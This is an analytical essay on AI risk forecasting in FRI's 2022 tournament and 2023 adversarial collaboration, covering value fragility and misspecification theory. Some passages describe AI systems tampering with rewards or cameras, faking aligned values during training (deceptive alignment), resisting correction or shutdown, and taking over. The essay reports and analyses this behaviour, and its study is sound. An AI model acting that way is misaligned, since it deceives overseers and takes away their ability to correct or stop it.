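# Did beliefs about how hard good AI values are to specify divide superforecasters from experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament?

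## The two studies and the idea of a narrow target

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Participants estimated the chance that AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other dangers would kill a large part of humanity, or all of it, by 2100. Some were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. Others were domain experts in a risk field such as AI, biology, nuclear weapons or climate. The experts gave far higher probabilities for AI catastrophe than the superforecasters did, and months of argument changed neither group's estimates much. In 2023 FRI followed up with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

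One possible reason for the gap between experts and superforecasters is their beliefs about the values of advanced AI systems, meaning the goals such systems would act on. A person may think that values good for people are hard to specify, and that even slight errors in them would do great harm. Other things equal, someone who thinks both will expect more danger from a powerful AI than someone who thinks neither. How much of the gap came from these two beliefs?

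The two beliefs were one source of the disagreement, but the data do not show that they were the only one. In its summary of the 2023 study, the Forecasting Research Institute names four key drivers of the disagreement: how long AI will take to far exceed human abilities, how commonly AI systems will develop goals that might lead to human extinction, whether killing every living person will remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society will respond to the danger. The second comes close to the two beliefs. A person could change their mind about any of the other three without changing their view of AI values, and the summary does not give each driver's share of the disagreement. Neither study was about the two beliefs, so any conclusion about them drawn from the forecasts is an inference.

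Something broader than views on AI may also have divided the tournament's participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher ones for biological risks and nuclear weapons. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Beliefs about AI values cannot explain why someone worries more about nuclear war. But the gap was widest on AI, so something particular to AI still needs explaining.

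### The 2022 tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered the study of superforecasters, led the team that called for volunteers in a public notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. The team said participants would make forecasts on AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war over the next three years, the next ten, and thirty years or more. They would also work in teams to write explanations good enough to change other people's minds. The tournament eventually had 172 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

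The tournament had 169 participants. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. She probably swapped the two numbers, because the table in the same post lists 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions. Over four stages, participants worked in teams to refine their own forecasts and written reasons.

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward the forecaster for accuracy. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already written in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. For dates after 2030, FRI therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each forecaster gave a personal estimate and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those whose predictions came closest scored highest. FRI also awarded prizes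 for good written reasons and bonus payments to people who both persuaded others and predicted their views well.

Reciprocal scoring rewards people for accurately predicting other people's opinions, which may or may not go with being right about AI. As Hadshar points out, superforecasters beat experts at it only because they were better at predicting fellow superforecasters, who form a small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Within both groups, higher scorers gave lower estimates of risk. The five AI experts in the top fifth of scorers gave a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction from AI by 2100, below the median for superforecasters as a whole. Five people are too few to conclude much from, but their answers suggest that the experts disagreed among themselves.

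FRI asked about two outcomes. A catastrophe, in the XPT's sense, is an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction means a human population below 5,000, so a few thousand survivors would still count as extinct. Hadshar gives these medians for AI as the cause:

| Outcome | Group | Number answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
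| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

For 2100, the experts' median is about 5.6 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about 8 times for extinction. (All the ratios here are calculated from the published medians and are not FRI's own figures.) The ratio for extinction is 200 in 2030 and about 37 in 2050, so the groups get closer in relative terms as the horizon lengthens. If they had agreed on when powerful AI would arrive and differed only on how likely it was to kill everyone once built, the ratio should have stayed roughly constant. The large drop suggests that they also disagreed about timing. This inference is weak at the near end, because the superforecasters' median for 2030 is one in a million and ratios based on such small numbers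 are unreliable.

Other sources give different figures for the same tournament, and most of the differences have simple causes. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), the full account of the 2023 study, cites the original tournament report and repeats all four medians for 2100. The abstract of the peer-reviewed version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), also reports that specialists were more pessimistic, especially about the long-run threat from AI, but omits the numbers. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, FRI's research director, recalls the AI extinction medians as 6% and 1%, which are actually the medians for extinction from all causes. A third pair, 2% and 0.225%, covers only the people who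 also answered a survey after the tournament.

It would be unwise to read the experts' 3% as the opinion of AI researchers at large. FRI's expert sample ranged from well-published AI researchers at leading laboratories and universities to graduate students in synthetic biology and generalists at think tanks who study existential risk. The AI medians come from about thirty of these people. Readers who commented on FRI's announcement pointed out that, according to the full report, 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, and about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meeting, against 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited means, and many of them regard AI as one of the gravest dangers. The 42% covers experts of every kind, so the share among the AI experts could be higher or lower.

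The superforecasters' record is also limited, because their reputation rests mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. In one long-running competition, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Nobody yet knows how well that skill applies to forecasts eight decades ahead, or to a subject as technical as the goals of machines that do not exist. The tournament established that two groups with different qualifications disagreed, but not which group was closer to the truth.

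### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

For the follow-up, FRI wanted fewer participants and much more time from each. It recruited 22 people, 11 for a skeptic group and 11 for a concerned group, and ran the project from April 1 to May 31, 2023.

The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the XPT. All had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament, and either the research team or other participants had found them good reasoners and cooperative colleagues. To find the concerned group, FRI started with names from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well. It looked for people whom it expected to put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe above 10% and who could explain that view clearly. Several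 also had strong public records as short-range forecasters.

Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. FRI asked the skeptics to read *Most Important Century*, Holden Karnofsky's series of essays arguing that AI could make this century decisive for humanity, along with other material recommended by Open Philanthropy staff. Most of the skeptics also attended question sessions with AI risk specialists from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The two groups talked mainly on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a one-to-one call with someone from the other group. They tried to summarise each other's views, then looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's forecast. FRI's staff moderated about 35 of these calls.

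The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined that as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", meaning one that begins before 2100 and keeps either world output below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the population below one million for at least a million years. This is far stricter than the XPT's definition of a catastrophe. A war that killed a third of humanity would be a catastrophe in the XPT's sense, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt within a few centuries.

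The median skeptic initially gave 0.10% and the median concerned participant 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Part of this small narrowing came from events outside the study, since several participants attributed their changes to the public and political reaction to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Initial forecasts varied widely within each group, from 4% to 65% among the concerned and from 0.0000001% to 3% among the skeptics. At least one concerned participant was therefore below the 10% that FRI had expected. The skeptics' average fell slightly, from 0.54% to 0.46%, although their median rose.

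Rosenberg and colleagues designed the second study, which the XPT had prompted, to find out what drives disagreement about AI risk. Its findings may not explain the disagreement in the first study, because FRI picked the two sides for their opposing views and the eleven concerned participants were not the XPT's panel of AI experts, although some of them may have taken part in both.

The XPT's extinction question and the 2023 study's existential catastrophe question are similar enough for a rough comparison. In the XPT, the median forecast was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, a ratio of about 8. In the 2023 study, the concerned group started at 25% and the skeptics at 0.10%, a ratio of 250. Each side's forecast in the 2023 study was therefore far from that of the XPT group it might seem to represent. Karger says in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris that the second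 project accentuated the disagreement.

A person at 25% and a person at 0.1% may disagree for different reasons than a person at 3% and one at 0.4%. Beliefs about AI values might matter a great deal between the extremes and little between the medians, or the other way round. FRI selected participants for their record and temperament as well as their opinions, and two of its skeptics were domain experts, so "skeptic" and "superforecaster" are not interchangeable. The 2023 study is better read as a close look at how thoughtful people on both sides reason. Anything it suggests about the XPT's experts is a hypothesis to check against evidence from the XPT itself.

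### A narrow target

The belief that few of the values an AI might acquire would be good for people can be called target narrowness. Its best-known statement is "Value is Fragile", a 2009 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky argues that a future that does not inherit human values in detail would contain almost nothing worth having, because human values have many separate parts, some of which are needed for any of the others to matter.

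Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. He imagines a mind with nearly everything people care about built into it, except the wish for variety. Such a mind might find the single best experience available and repeat it forever. In another example, the mind lacks only a concern that somebody should be there to feel things, and it goes on making discoveries with no one to enjoy them. He claims that for more than one of these values, though not necessarily all, leaving out that value alone would be fatal, and that a designer who gets most of the list right has therefore not secured most of the value.

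This argument makes two separate claims, one about specification difficulty and one about the harm from slight errors. Suppose someone hires a cook to make a meal for a friend and has to leave written instructions. Specification difficulty is how hard it is to write instructions that lead to a meal the friend would be happy to eat. The harm from slight errors is how much goes wrong when the meal comes close to that but misses. If the friend is fussy, the instructions may run to pages and still leave something out, but the worst result is a disappointing meal. If the friend has a severe nut allergy, one wrong ingredient could kill them, but "no nuts" is easy to write. In Yudkowsky's view both problems apply, as if the friend had a great many allergies and nobody had the full list.

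The two beliefs are related, because the less harm a near miss does, the more sets of values are acceptable and the easier it is to hit one of them. But testing the worry about specification requires evidence on whether developers can reliably get the values they aim for, while testing the worry about slight errors requires evidence on how a powerful system behaves when its values are a little off. A forecaster could be alarmed about one and not the other, and readers couldn't tell which from a single low probability of extinction.

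Developers train an AI system and then see how it behaves, rather than writing its values down as a list. Making the system's goals and conduct match what people intend or would endorse is usually called alignment. The narrowness of the target is one reason to think alignment is hard, but it does not settle whether alignment will fail, since someone can believe the target is narrow and still trust developers to hit it.

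Yudkowsky's claim also differs in subject from FRI's questions to its forecasters. His essay is about whether the future is worth anything, while the XPT's questions are about deaths. A world of healthy people who repeat one pleasant afternoon forever would be a disaster by his standard, but it would not count as a catastrophe, an extinction or an existential catastrophe in either study.

The argument that faulty values would lead to mass death needs another premise, usually instrumental convergence. This is the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, avoiding destruction and keeping others from interfering. If it holds, an AI with slightly wrong values might compete with people for what they need to live, whatever its final goals. Someone who rejects the hypothesis can agree with all of "Value is Fragile"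 and still forecast a low chance of extinction.

One reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary broadly shared the concerned group's probabilities, but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. For a slightly looser outcome, the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median skeptic in the 2023 study gave a probability of 1% and the median concerned participant gave 32%. The skeptics' figure is roughly ten times the one they gave for existential catastrophe. Some apparent confidence about AI may therefore be confidence that at least a few people would survive, which has little to do with the values an AI would have.

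## How beliefs about AI values would change a catastrophe forecast

A forecast of existential catastrophe from AI combines several judgements, and only some of them are about values. Writing the catastrophe as a chain of events separates them. Each event gets a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and the forecast is the product of all the probabilities. For a catastrophe that comes from an AI's bad values, the chain could run like this:

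| Step | What has to happen | Belief about values that enters |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Developers build powerful AI by 2100 | Neither |
| Miss | Its values fall outside the set people would accept | Specification difficulty |
| Conflict | The miss leads it to act against people | Harm from slight errors |
| Success | It succeeds despite what people do to stop it | Neither |
| Outcome | The result meets the definition of existential catastrophe | Harm from slight errors |

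Someone who gives these steps probabilities of 90%, 50%, 40%, 30% and 20% forecasts about a 1.1% chance of catastrophe, although none of the five figures looks extreme. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith has broken the risk into a similar series of premises.

"Acceptable" here means values that people would endorse after careful thought, so an AI whose values fall slightly short has missed, even if it never hurts anyone. Under this definition, the difficulty of specifying good values affects only the chance of a miss. The harm from slight errors affects whether the AI acts against people and whether the result is bad enough to count as a catastrophe. If any harmless values were acceptable, the chance of a miss would also depend partly on how harmful slight errors are. The forecast would stay the same, but two people who expect the same events could give different answers about how likely AI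 is to be misaligned if they used different definitions.

Rosenberg and colleagues name four drivers of disagreement, which affect different steps in the chain. The time AI takes to far exceed human abilities affects arrival. How commonly AI systems develop goals that might lead to extinction covers both miss and conflict, so this driver mixes the two beliefs about values. Society's response affects success, and the difficulty of killing every living person affects both success and outcome.

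An AI could contribute to a catastrophe without having bad values. For example, a person might order an obedient AI to design a weapon. FRI's question doesn't obviously exclude such misuse, so a full forecast would add its probability to the product. This addition matters most when the total forecast is very low. If half of a skeptic's 0.12% comes from misuse, the whole chain accounts for only 0.06%.

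A chain of steps also tends to produce low forecasts, because each added step multiplies the total by a number below one. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the concerned participants described their position the other way round, saying that many things must go right to avoid extinction. The skeptics left this out when they summarised the concerned position. The two descriptions are compatible, but a person who starts from the concerned participants' description will probably assign higher probabilities to the steps in the chain.

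### Two ways to produce the same gap

The closing medians of the 2023 study, 20% and 0.12%, differ by a factor of about 167. (FRI published the medians. The calculations from them, here and below, are not FRI's, and the probabilities for single steps are illustrations rather than anyone's forecasts.)

Disagreement about whether powerful AI will arrive accounts for almost none of this factor, at least on FRI's definition of powerful AI, which is AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median skeptic gave such AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. Some skeptics argued that an AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that many remaining tasks would still require humans. The two groups may therefore disagree about the arrival of an AI that could overpower humanity.

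Suppose both sides put the chance that powerful AI arrives at 90%, and a concerned forecaster also puts the chance of a miss at 90%. To forecast a 20% chance of catastrophe, that forecaster must give the other three steps a combined probability of about 25%. If a skeptic agrees on everything except the chance of a miss, the skeptic must put that chance at about 0.5% to reach a forecast of 0.12%. That means being more than 99% sure that developers will give a powerful AI values people would accept.

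Very few people are that confident about an unfinished piece of engineering, and the figure looks even stranger if developers build many such systems. With a hundred powerful AIs, each with an independent 0.5% chance of a miss, the chance that at least one misses is about 39%. To keep the combined chance near 0.5%, each system's chance would have to be roughly one in 18,000. Assuming independence overstates the combined chance, because systems trained in similar ways would tend to fail together. Even without that assumption, a disagreement about specification alone would have to be extreme to produce the whole gap.

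Smaller disagreements can produce the same gap if they are spread across several steps. If both sides give arrival a 90% probability, they need to differ by a factor of only about 3.6 at each of the other four steps. The concerned forecaster could give each of those steps 69% and the skeptic 19%. Reasonable people often disagree by that much about a hard question, and four such disagreements in the same direction lower the forecast from 20% to 0.12%.

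In this second example, a skeptic who adopted only the concerned side's figure for a miss would move from 0.12% to 0.43%. Also adopting its figures for conflict and outcome would raise the forecast to 5.6%. That is still well below 20%, because the two sides would still disagree about whether an AI could succeed against human resistance. The 5.6% figure also overstates the effect of beliefs about values, since conflict and outcome depend on other things too, such as how hard it is to kill people in remote places.

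The example also shows that the number of percentage points one belief contributes depends on the order in which the skeptic's beliefs change. If the skeptic changes the figure for a miss first, the forecast rises by about 0.3 points. If the skeptic changes it last, after accepting everything else, the forecast rises by about 14 points. The change multiplies the forecast by 3.6 in either order, so factors are the better measure of how much a belief matters.

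The XPT groups' median forecasts for extinction by 2100 differed by a factor of only about 8, so a single belief could more easily explain the whole gap. If the experts put the chance of failing to give AI good values at 90% and the groups agreed on everything else, the superforecasters would need to put it at about 11%. That is optimistic, but a thoughtful person could believe it. If the disagreement were spread evenly over four steps, the groups would need to differ by a factor of only about 1.7 at each. They probably disagreed about timing too, which would leave less of the gap for beliefs about values to explain.

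These examples treat each group as one person with one chain of probabilities. But the person with the median answer on one question may be at an extreme on another, so the medians for separate steps need not multiply to the median for the whole chain. The arithmetic can show how large a disagreement would have to be, but only the forecasters' own answers can show which step it was on.

### When an omission becomes a disaster

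Whether a slight error in an AI's values would do much harm is partly a mathematical question. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a robot that works from an incomplete list of what a person values. The person cares about L features of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one feature means less of another. Each feature has a floor below which it cannot fall. The person can change the world only through the robot, and the robot's objective includes only J of the features, where J is smaller than L.

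Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first show that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above it, the robot could lower that feature slightly to raise a listed one and score higher, so the state would not be final. They note that this isn't necessarily bad, because the gains in the listed features might be worth the losses.

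They then prove that, under certain conditions, the losses always win in the end. Choose any level of utility, however low, and the robot will eventually push the person to that level or below it. For this to happen:

- The objective must stay fixed, leave out at least one feature and always reward more of the features it lists.
- The robot must optimise completely, which means bringing its objective up to the highest possible value or as near to it as it can get.
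- Moving far enough in any direction must lead to a world that is either impossible or worse for the person. In mathematical terms, the feasible states at or above any given level of utility must form a compact set.
- At least one omitted feature must have a low enough floor. How low depends on how bad an outcome the theorem is supposed to guarantee.

The proof starts with the feasible states that leave the person with at least the chosen level of utility. Compactness guarantees that one of these tolerable states ranks highest on the robot's objective. If the omitted feature can still fall in that state, the robot can reduce it to increase a listed feature, which gives a feasible state with a higher score. That new state can't be tolerable, so a robot that keeps raising its score has to leave the tolerable states. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a converse. Without compactness, there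 is some incomplete objective that a robot can pursue to the limit while the person keeps returning to a tolerable level.

The compactness condition holds, for instance, when each feature contributes separately to utility and to resource use, each unit uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and the benefit per unit of resources never rises and eventually shrinks towards zero. Most people's enjoyment of most things roughly follows this pattern of diminishing returns.

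Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the system's objective includes only the first two. Total utility is the sum of the four values, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. As the system optimises, utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. Utility ends lower than it began whichever two features the designers include.

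The paper's formulas also show that the size of the loss depends on the kind of error. The totals given here do not appear in the paper but are calculated from its formulas, assuming that no feature can fall below zero. The best possible arrangement gives each of the four features 5 units, for a total of 20. A system that optimises only two features ends at about 14.1, and one that optimises three ends at about 17.3. If the objective includes all four but gives one 20% too much weight and another 20% too little, the total is about 19.8, a loss of 1%.

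So the theorem is about objectives that leave out something people care about. It does not apply to an AI whose objective includes everything people care about in slightly wrong proportions. Omissions also don't lead to ruin if the omitted features cannot fall very far, as in this version of the example. Human survival can fall very far, so an AI whose objective leaves out people's lives, or the air and food they depend on, would be deadly. An AI whose objective leaves out novelty might produce a dull world in which people survive.

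The theorem is not evidence that good values are hard to specify, because the model assumes that the designer cannot list everything. It also assumes that nobody interferes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the result no longer holds if the robot has to keep all the omitted features at their starting levels, since every gain in its objective is then a real gain. They concede that this is hard to do when the set of omitted features is large and unknown.

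Regular correction is another solution. In a version of the model where the person can change the objective or switch the robot off at fixed intervals, switching it off immediately is the only policy that is safe against the worst possible robot. But if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough, the person can list whichever features matter most at each moment and be better off each time. Combining correction with limits on side effects leads to the best possible state. All this requires that the robot does not stop the person from changing its objective.

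Forecasters could therefore accept the theorem and still disagree about extinction. Someone who expects companies to keep correcting their systems will doubt that an AI would pursue a fixed objective forever without interference, while someone who accepts instrumental convergence will think this becomes realistic when it matters most, because a capable AI would resist correction. The two may give the same chance of a miss but disagree about conflict and success.

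### How close is close enough

A few months before the 2023 study began, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argued against the idea that small errors in an AI's values are disastrous, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022). People already differ in their values, and would probably still differ however long they reflected. Even one person might reach different values depending on how their reflection went. Human values therefore cover a region rather than a single point, and an AI somewhere in that region should be no worse, on average, than letting other humans decide the future. Grace sees a larger region around this one, containing agents that have worse values but that incentives can keep in line, although this larger region is probably smaller for very capable agents.

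If this is right, developers who cannot align an AI perfectly may still avoid disaster by getting close enough. As Grace says, nobody knows how close they need to get.

Grace also disputes Yudkowsky's use of the word "fragile". His examples remove a whole value, such as boredom, and Grace thinks this reveals little about the effect of smaller errors. By the same reasoning, human faces would be fragile, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. A child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, but an AI system trained on many photographs almost never leaves it out. Grace suspects that when Yudkowsky wrote his essay in 2009, writing values down from memory seemed closer to how AI systems would be given them, and that people kept his conclusion after machine learning changed the method. The content-recommendation figures fit this distinction between small errors and missing values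 well, since wrong weights did far less harm there than missing features.

A simple bound supports part of Grace's case by showing that errors in an AI's values do only small harm if they are small everywhere. Suppose an AI's valuation of every possible state of the world is within some small amount of the human valuation. The AI can overrate its own favourite state by that amount and underrate humanity's favourite by the same amount, so the state it picks can be worse for people than humanity's favourite by at most twice that amount.

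An AI can learn to value almost every familiar situation correctly and still be badly wrong about an unusual one. Suppose an AI learns from human approval and is told to keep people safe. In ordinary life, scenes that look safe on camera usually are safe, so nearly all of its judgments would be correct. But if it gives its highest score to a world in which it has tampered with the cameras, its values are useless for choosing an outcome that keeps people safe. A weak AI might never come across that world, but a powerful one that searches for the highest score would be led to the situations it overrates.

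This also limits the comparison with faces. A system that has seen many faces can produce a typical one by imitation. Searching for the image that a face-recognising program rates most highly is a different task, and the result often doesn't look like a face at all. People will want advanced AI to achieve things nobody has achieved before, which is closer to searching than to imitating. How worrying this is depends on whether developers can train systems that search hard without exploiting such mistakes.

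Grace asks for a concrete example of values that are disastrous yet close enough to human ones that training might produce them. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* includes a possible answer. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to minimise suffering. The two may think and live in very similar ways, but given unlimited power, one would aim for a universe full of bliss and the other for an empty one, which would count as extinction. However, a negative utilitarian gives happiness no weight, so this is another example of a value being omitted entirely, and it leaves Grace's point about small differences in weight largely intact.

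Grace does allow that the error could be enormous in one case, where a system understands that it is in training, pretends to have the intended values and pursues quite different ones once released. Its real values could then be almost anything, however well it behaved in training. Grace's optimism about near misses applies only if developers avoid such deception.

Several of Grace's other arguments are about whether an AI with the wrong values would act against people. An AI that cares mainly about winning its current timed chess game has no reason to spend the game gathering resources. Seizing the world would take enormous resources, and for most goals it may never be the best plan. Some systems, which Grace calls "pseudo-agents", might also pursue goals without looking for every way to advance them, as an employee can work for a company's profits without considering crime. Such systems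 would not meet the theorem's assumption of complete optimisation.

*Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* suggests that this last point depends on how very capable AI is developed. If systems rapidly rewrite themselves to become more capable, they are likely to end up thoroughly maximising some goal. If an economy of pseudo-agents gradually builds better pseudo-agents, trust and reliability will shape them more, and buyers may prefer less single-minded systems. A forecaster's view of the speed of AI progress can therefore change their estimate of the chance of conflict, even if their view of how hard values are to specify stays the same.

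Grace thinks enough of the uncertainties might turn out badly to make existential risk a reasonable concern, but sees no way to conclude that catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely. Someone persuaded by all of these arguments could still give a forecast well above the median skeptic's.

### Lost value and lost lives

The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) definition of existential catastrophe may exclude much of the risk of a ruined future. One reader who commented on FRI's summary estimated that the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential risk they expected from AI.

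In one of the reader's scenarios, AIs violently take over and kill hundreds of millions or billions of people. The AIs leave a fair number of people alive and give them a tiny share of resources, perhaps a billionth, which could still support a very large population. The world economy grows rapidly, so neither the output test nor the population test is met. In other scenarios, nobody needs to die. AIs might gain control of a powerful country and gradually extend their influence, or win legal rights and acquire most of the world's wealth by working for it. The reader accepted that people might disagree about how bad these peaceful takeovers are.

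FRI's researchers replied that they had first wanted a definition closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's, which also covers permanent dystopia and the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. After interviews with experts, they could not find satisfactory criteria for deciding whether either had happened. Their concerned advisers thought extinction and unrecoverable collapse would cover enough of the danger.

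A forecast could depend heavily on what the forecaster expects an AI to do after taking over. Someone who gives AI takeover a 20% chance, but thinks only a quarter of takeovers would meet FRI's definition, should answer 5%. Someone with the same opinion of AI values and the same estimate of takeover, who expects nearly every takeover to kill everyone, should answer close to 20%.

To get from the fragility of value to extinction, an argument must assume both instrumental convergence and an AI that cares too little about people to spare even a few. An AI that controlled a planet's resources would need very few of them to keep a million people alive, so a slight concern for human life might be enough for it to do so.

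Among AIs with flawed values, those whose values are closest to human ones may be the least likely to kill everyone. An AI that has learned nearly all human values has probably learned some concern for living people, so it may build a future that humans would find pointless or sad without wiping them out. An AI whose values have almost nothing to do with human ones has no such reason to spare people. There are exceptions, such as a negative utilitarian AI, which might kill everyone to prevent suffering. But in general, believing that large errors are likely should raise an extinction forecast more than believing that small errors would ruin the value of the future.

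The harm from slight errors in an AI's values also matters more to a forecast when slight errors are common. Suppose a large error leads an AI to act against people 60% of the time, and a slight error 10%. If nine errors in ten are slight, the overall chance of conflict after an error is 15%. A forecaster who came to think slight errors were just as dangerous as large ones would raise that chance to 60%, four times as high. If only half of all errors are slight, the same change of mind would raise the chance from 35% to 60%, a factor of 1.7. So beliefs about the danger of slight errors have the most influence on the forecasts of people who expect developers to come close to the right values.

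FRI's two outcome definitions allow a rough estimate of how much the groups disagree about the last step, whether a disaster would also be an existential catastrophe. The median probability given to the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years was 32% among the concerned and 1% among the skeptics. If existential catastrophes are mostly a subset of such disasters, the concerned group's medians imply that about 63% of the disasters would also be existential catastrophes, and the skeptics' medians imply about 12%. The groups therefore differ by a factor of about 5 on the last step and a factor of 32 on everything before it. The estimate is crude because it compares medians from separate questions, and because a slow collapse could be an existential catastrophe without killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. Beliefs about values may not explain even the factor of 5.

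## What forecasters and experts wrote about AI values

Participants in both studies also wrote down the reasons for their forecasts, and some of these were about the values an AI would have.

### What the 2022 teams argued

Each team in the tournament wrote a rationale, a summary of its members' arguments for higher and lower forecasts. Hadshar sorts the arguments about AI catastrophe and extinction into six topics. The teams mainly debated whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, and whether it would have any plausible way of killing enough people to cause either outcome. They also discussed whether an AI would have an incentive to do so, whether it would emerge suddenly, whether it would be misaligned and whether people would hand it power.

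Forecasters hardly mentioned the two beliefs when they wrote about misalignment. The optimistic arguments were that AI safety was a growing field and that AI systems could keep one another in check. The pessimistic arguments were that safety research was falling behind, that companies would put profit first, that the danger sounded too strange to attract enough money and that developers might get only a few attempts. One team cited a forecasting contest in which people had underestimated AI progress on most benchmarks but overestimated it on the only one related to safety. These arguments concern whether people will work hard and fast enough, and someone could make all of them while believing that a wide range of AI values would be acceptable.

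The discussion of incentives came closer to the question of how hard good values are to specify. One team's AI expert considered an AI that tries to maximise a reward, and argued that tampering with the reward would usually be easier than earning it as intended. People who noticed would want to reprogram the AI or switch it off, which would give it a reason to stop them. This argument combines the belief that good values are hard to specify, because developers can reward only a stand-in for what they want, with the belief that the resulting error leads to conflict. Another team imagined an AI that protects metals from corrosion by removing oxygen from the air. Its goal leaves out something people need, much like the robot's goal in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

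Optimists in one team replied that it was unlikely that all AIs would have "ill intent", and that an AI that got involved in human affairs would rather control people than destroy them. But the AI that removes oxygen needs no ill intent, and one such system might be enough to cause a catastrophe. The optimists also asked why an AI would limit itself to the Earth's resources when there are far more elsewhere. This is a better reply because it gives an indifferent AI a reason to leave people alone, but it doesn't explain why the AI wouldn't use the Earth's resources before leaving.

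Hadshar identifies the arguments by team, not by author, so a reader can't tell whether experts worried about reward tampering more than superforecasters did. In describing the forecasting questions on AI risk, Hadshar mentions none about how hard alignment is, and says that the tournament had no conditional questions about extinction from AI. A survey after the tournament included some conditional forecasts, but the conditions were about the arrival of powerful AI, not its values.

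Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought the organisers missed an opportunity by spreading the persuasion over 59 questions. In remarks that a reader quotes under Hadshar's post, he says he would have preferred to concentrate on a few cruxes, such as when an unaligned AI would become dangerous and how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He was left with large disagreements about whether AI would have a big impact this century, and guessed that about half of this came from differing views on how powerful AI would become.

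If no question asked about alignment difficulty, neither group gave a probability for either belief, and nobody can calculate from the XPT how much of the gap the beliefs explain. We also can't infer much from how little the teams wrote about them, because a team that has to justify a forecast about deaths will naturally write about weapons and remote villages, even if its members have strong opinions about AI values.

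### The concerned case in 2023

The 2023 study covers values in much more detail. Rosenberg and colleagues gave skeptics false names starting with A to K and concerned participants false names starting with P to Z. In a survey at the end of the project, they asked everyone for the three best arguments put forward by each side. They quote some of the answers but do not count how often each argument appeared. Participants may also have had reasons for their own forecasts other than the arguments they named.

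Riley stated most clearly that the target is narrow, writing that developers would have to direct AI systems towards the "very narrow and delicate target of maintaining human civilization and its autonomy". Otherwise, Riley wrote, the systems would very probably not consider human existence optimal. This combines the belief that the target is hard to hit with the belief that an AI that misses it would prefer a world without people. Riley's target also includes autonomy, so an AI could miss it without killing anyone. Riley forecast a 30% chance of existential catastrophe, and so must have thought there was a good chance that developers would hit the target or that something else would prevent catastrophe.

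Other concerned participants wrote more simply that alignment is hard. Ume and Yael both called it really hard. Stella's reason was that many very competent people had worked on AI safety and made very limited progress. This is some evidence of difficulty, but one would also expect slow progress from a young field that doesn't yet have the systems it most needs to study. None of these participants said in these comments whether alignment is hard because the target is narrow.

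In a call with the skeptic Blake, Wesley attributed about 95% of the worry to two unsolved problems. These were scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check, and deceptive alignment, Grace's case of a system that fakes good values in training. Wesley expected things to be fine if researchers solved both, and still gave humanity about even odds if they didn't, because people might get lucky and not need the solutions. It's unclear from this estimate whether the luck would be that AI had acceptable values anyway or that its bad values did little harm. Riley's statement sounds far more pessimistic about what happens without successful alignment, so the concerned participants didn't all hold the two beliefs equally strongly.

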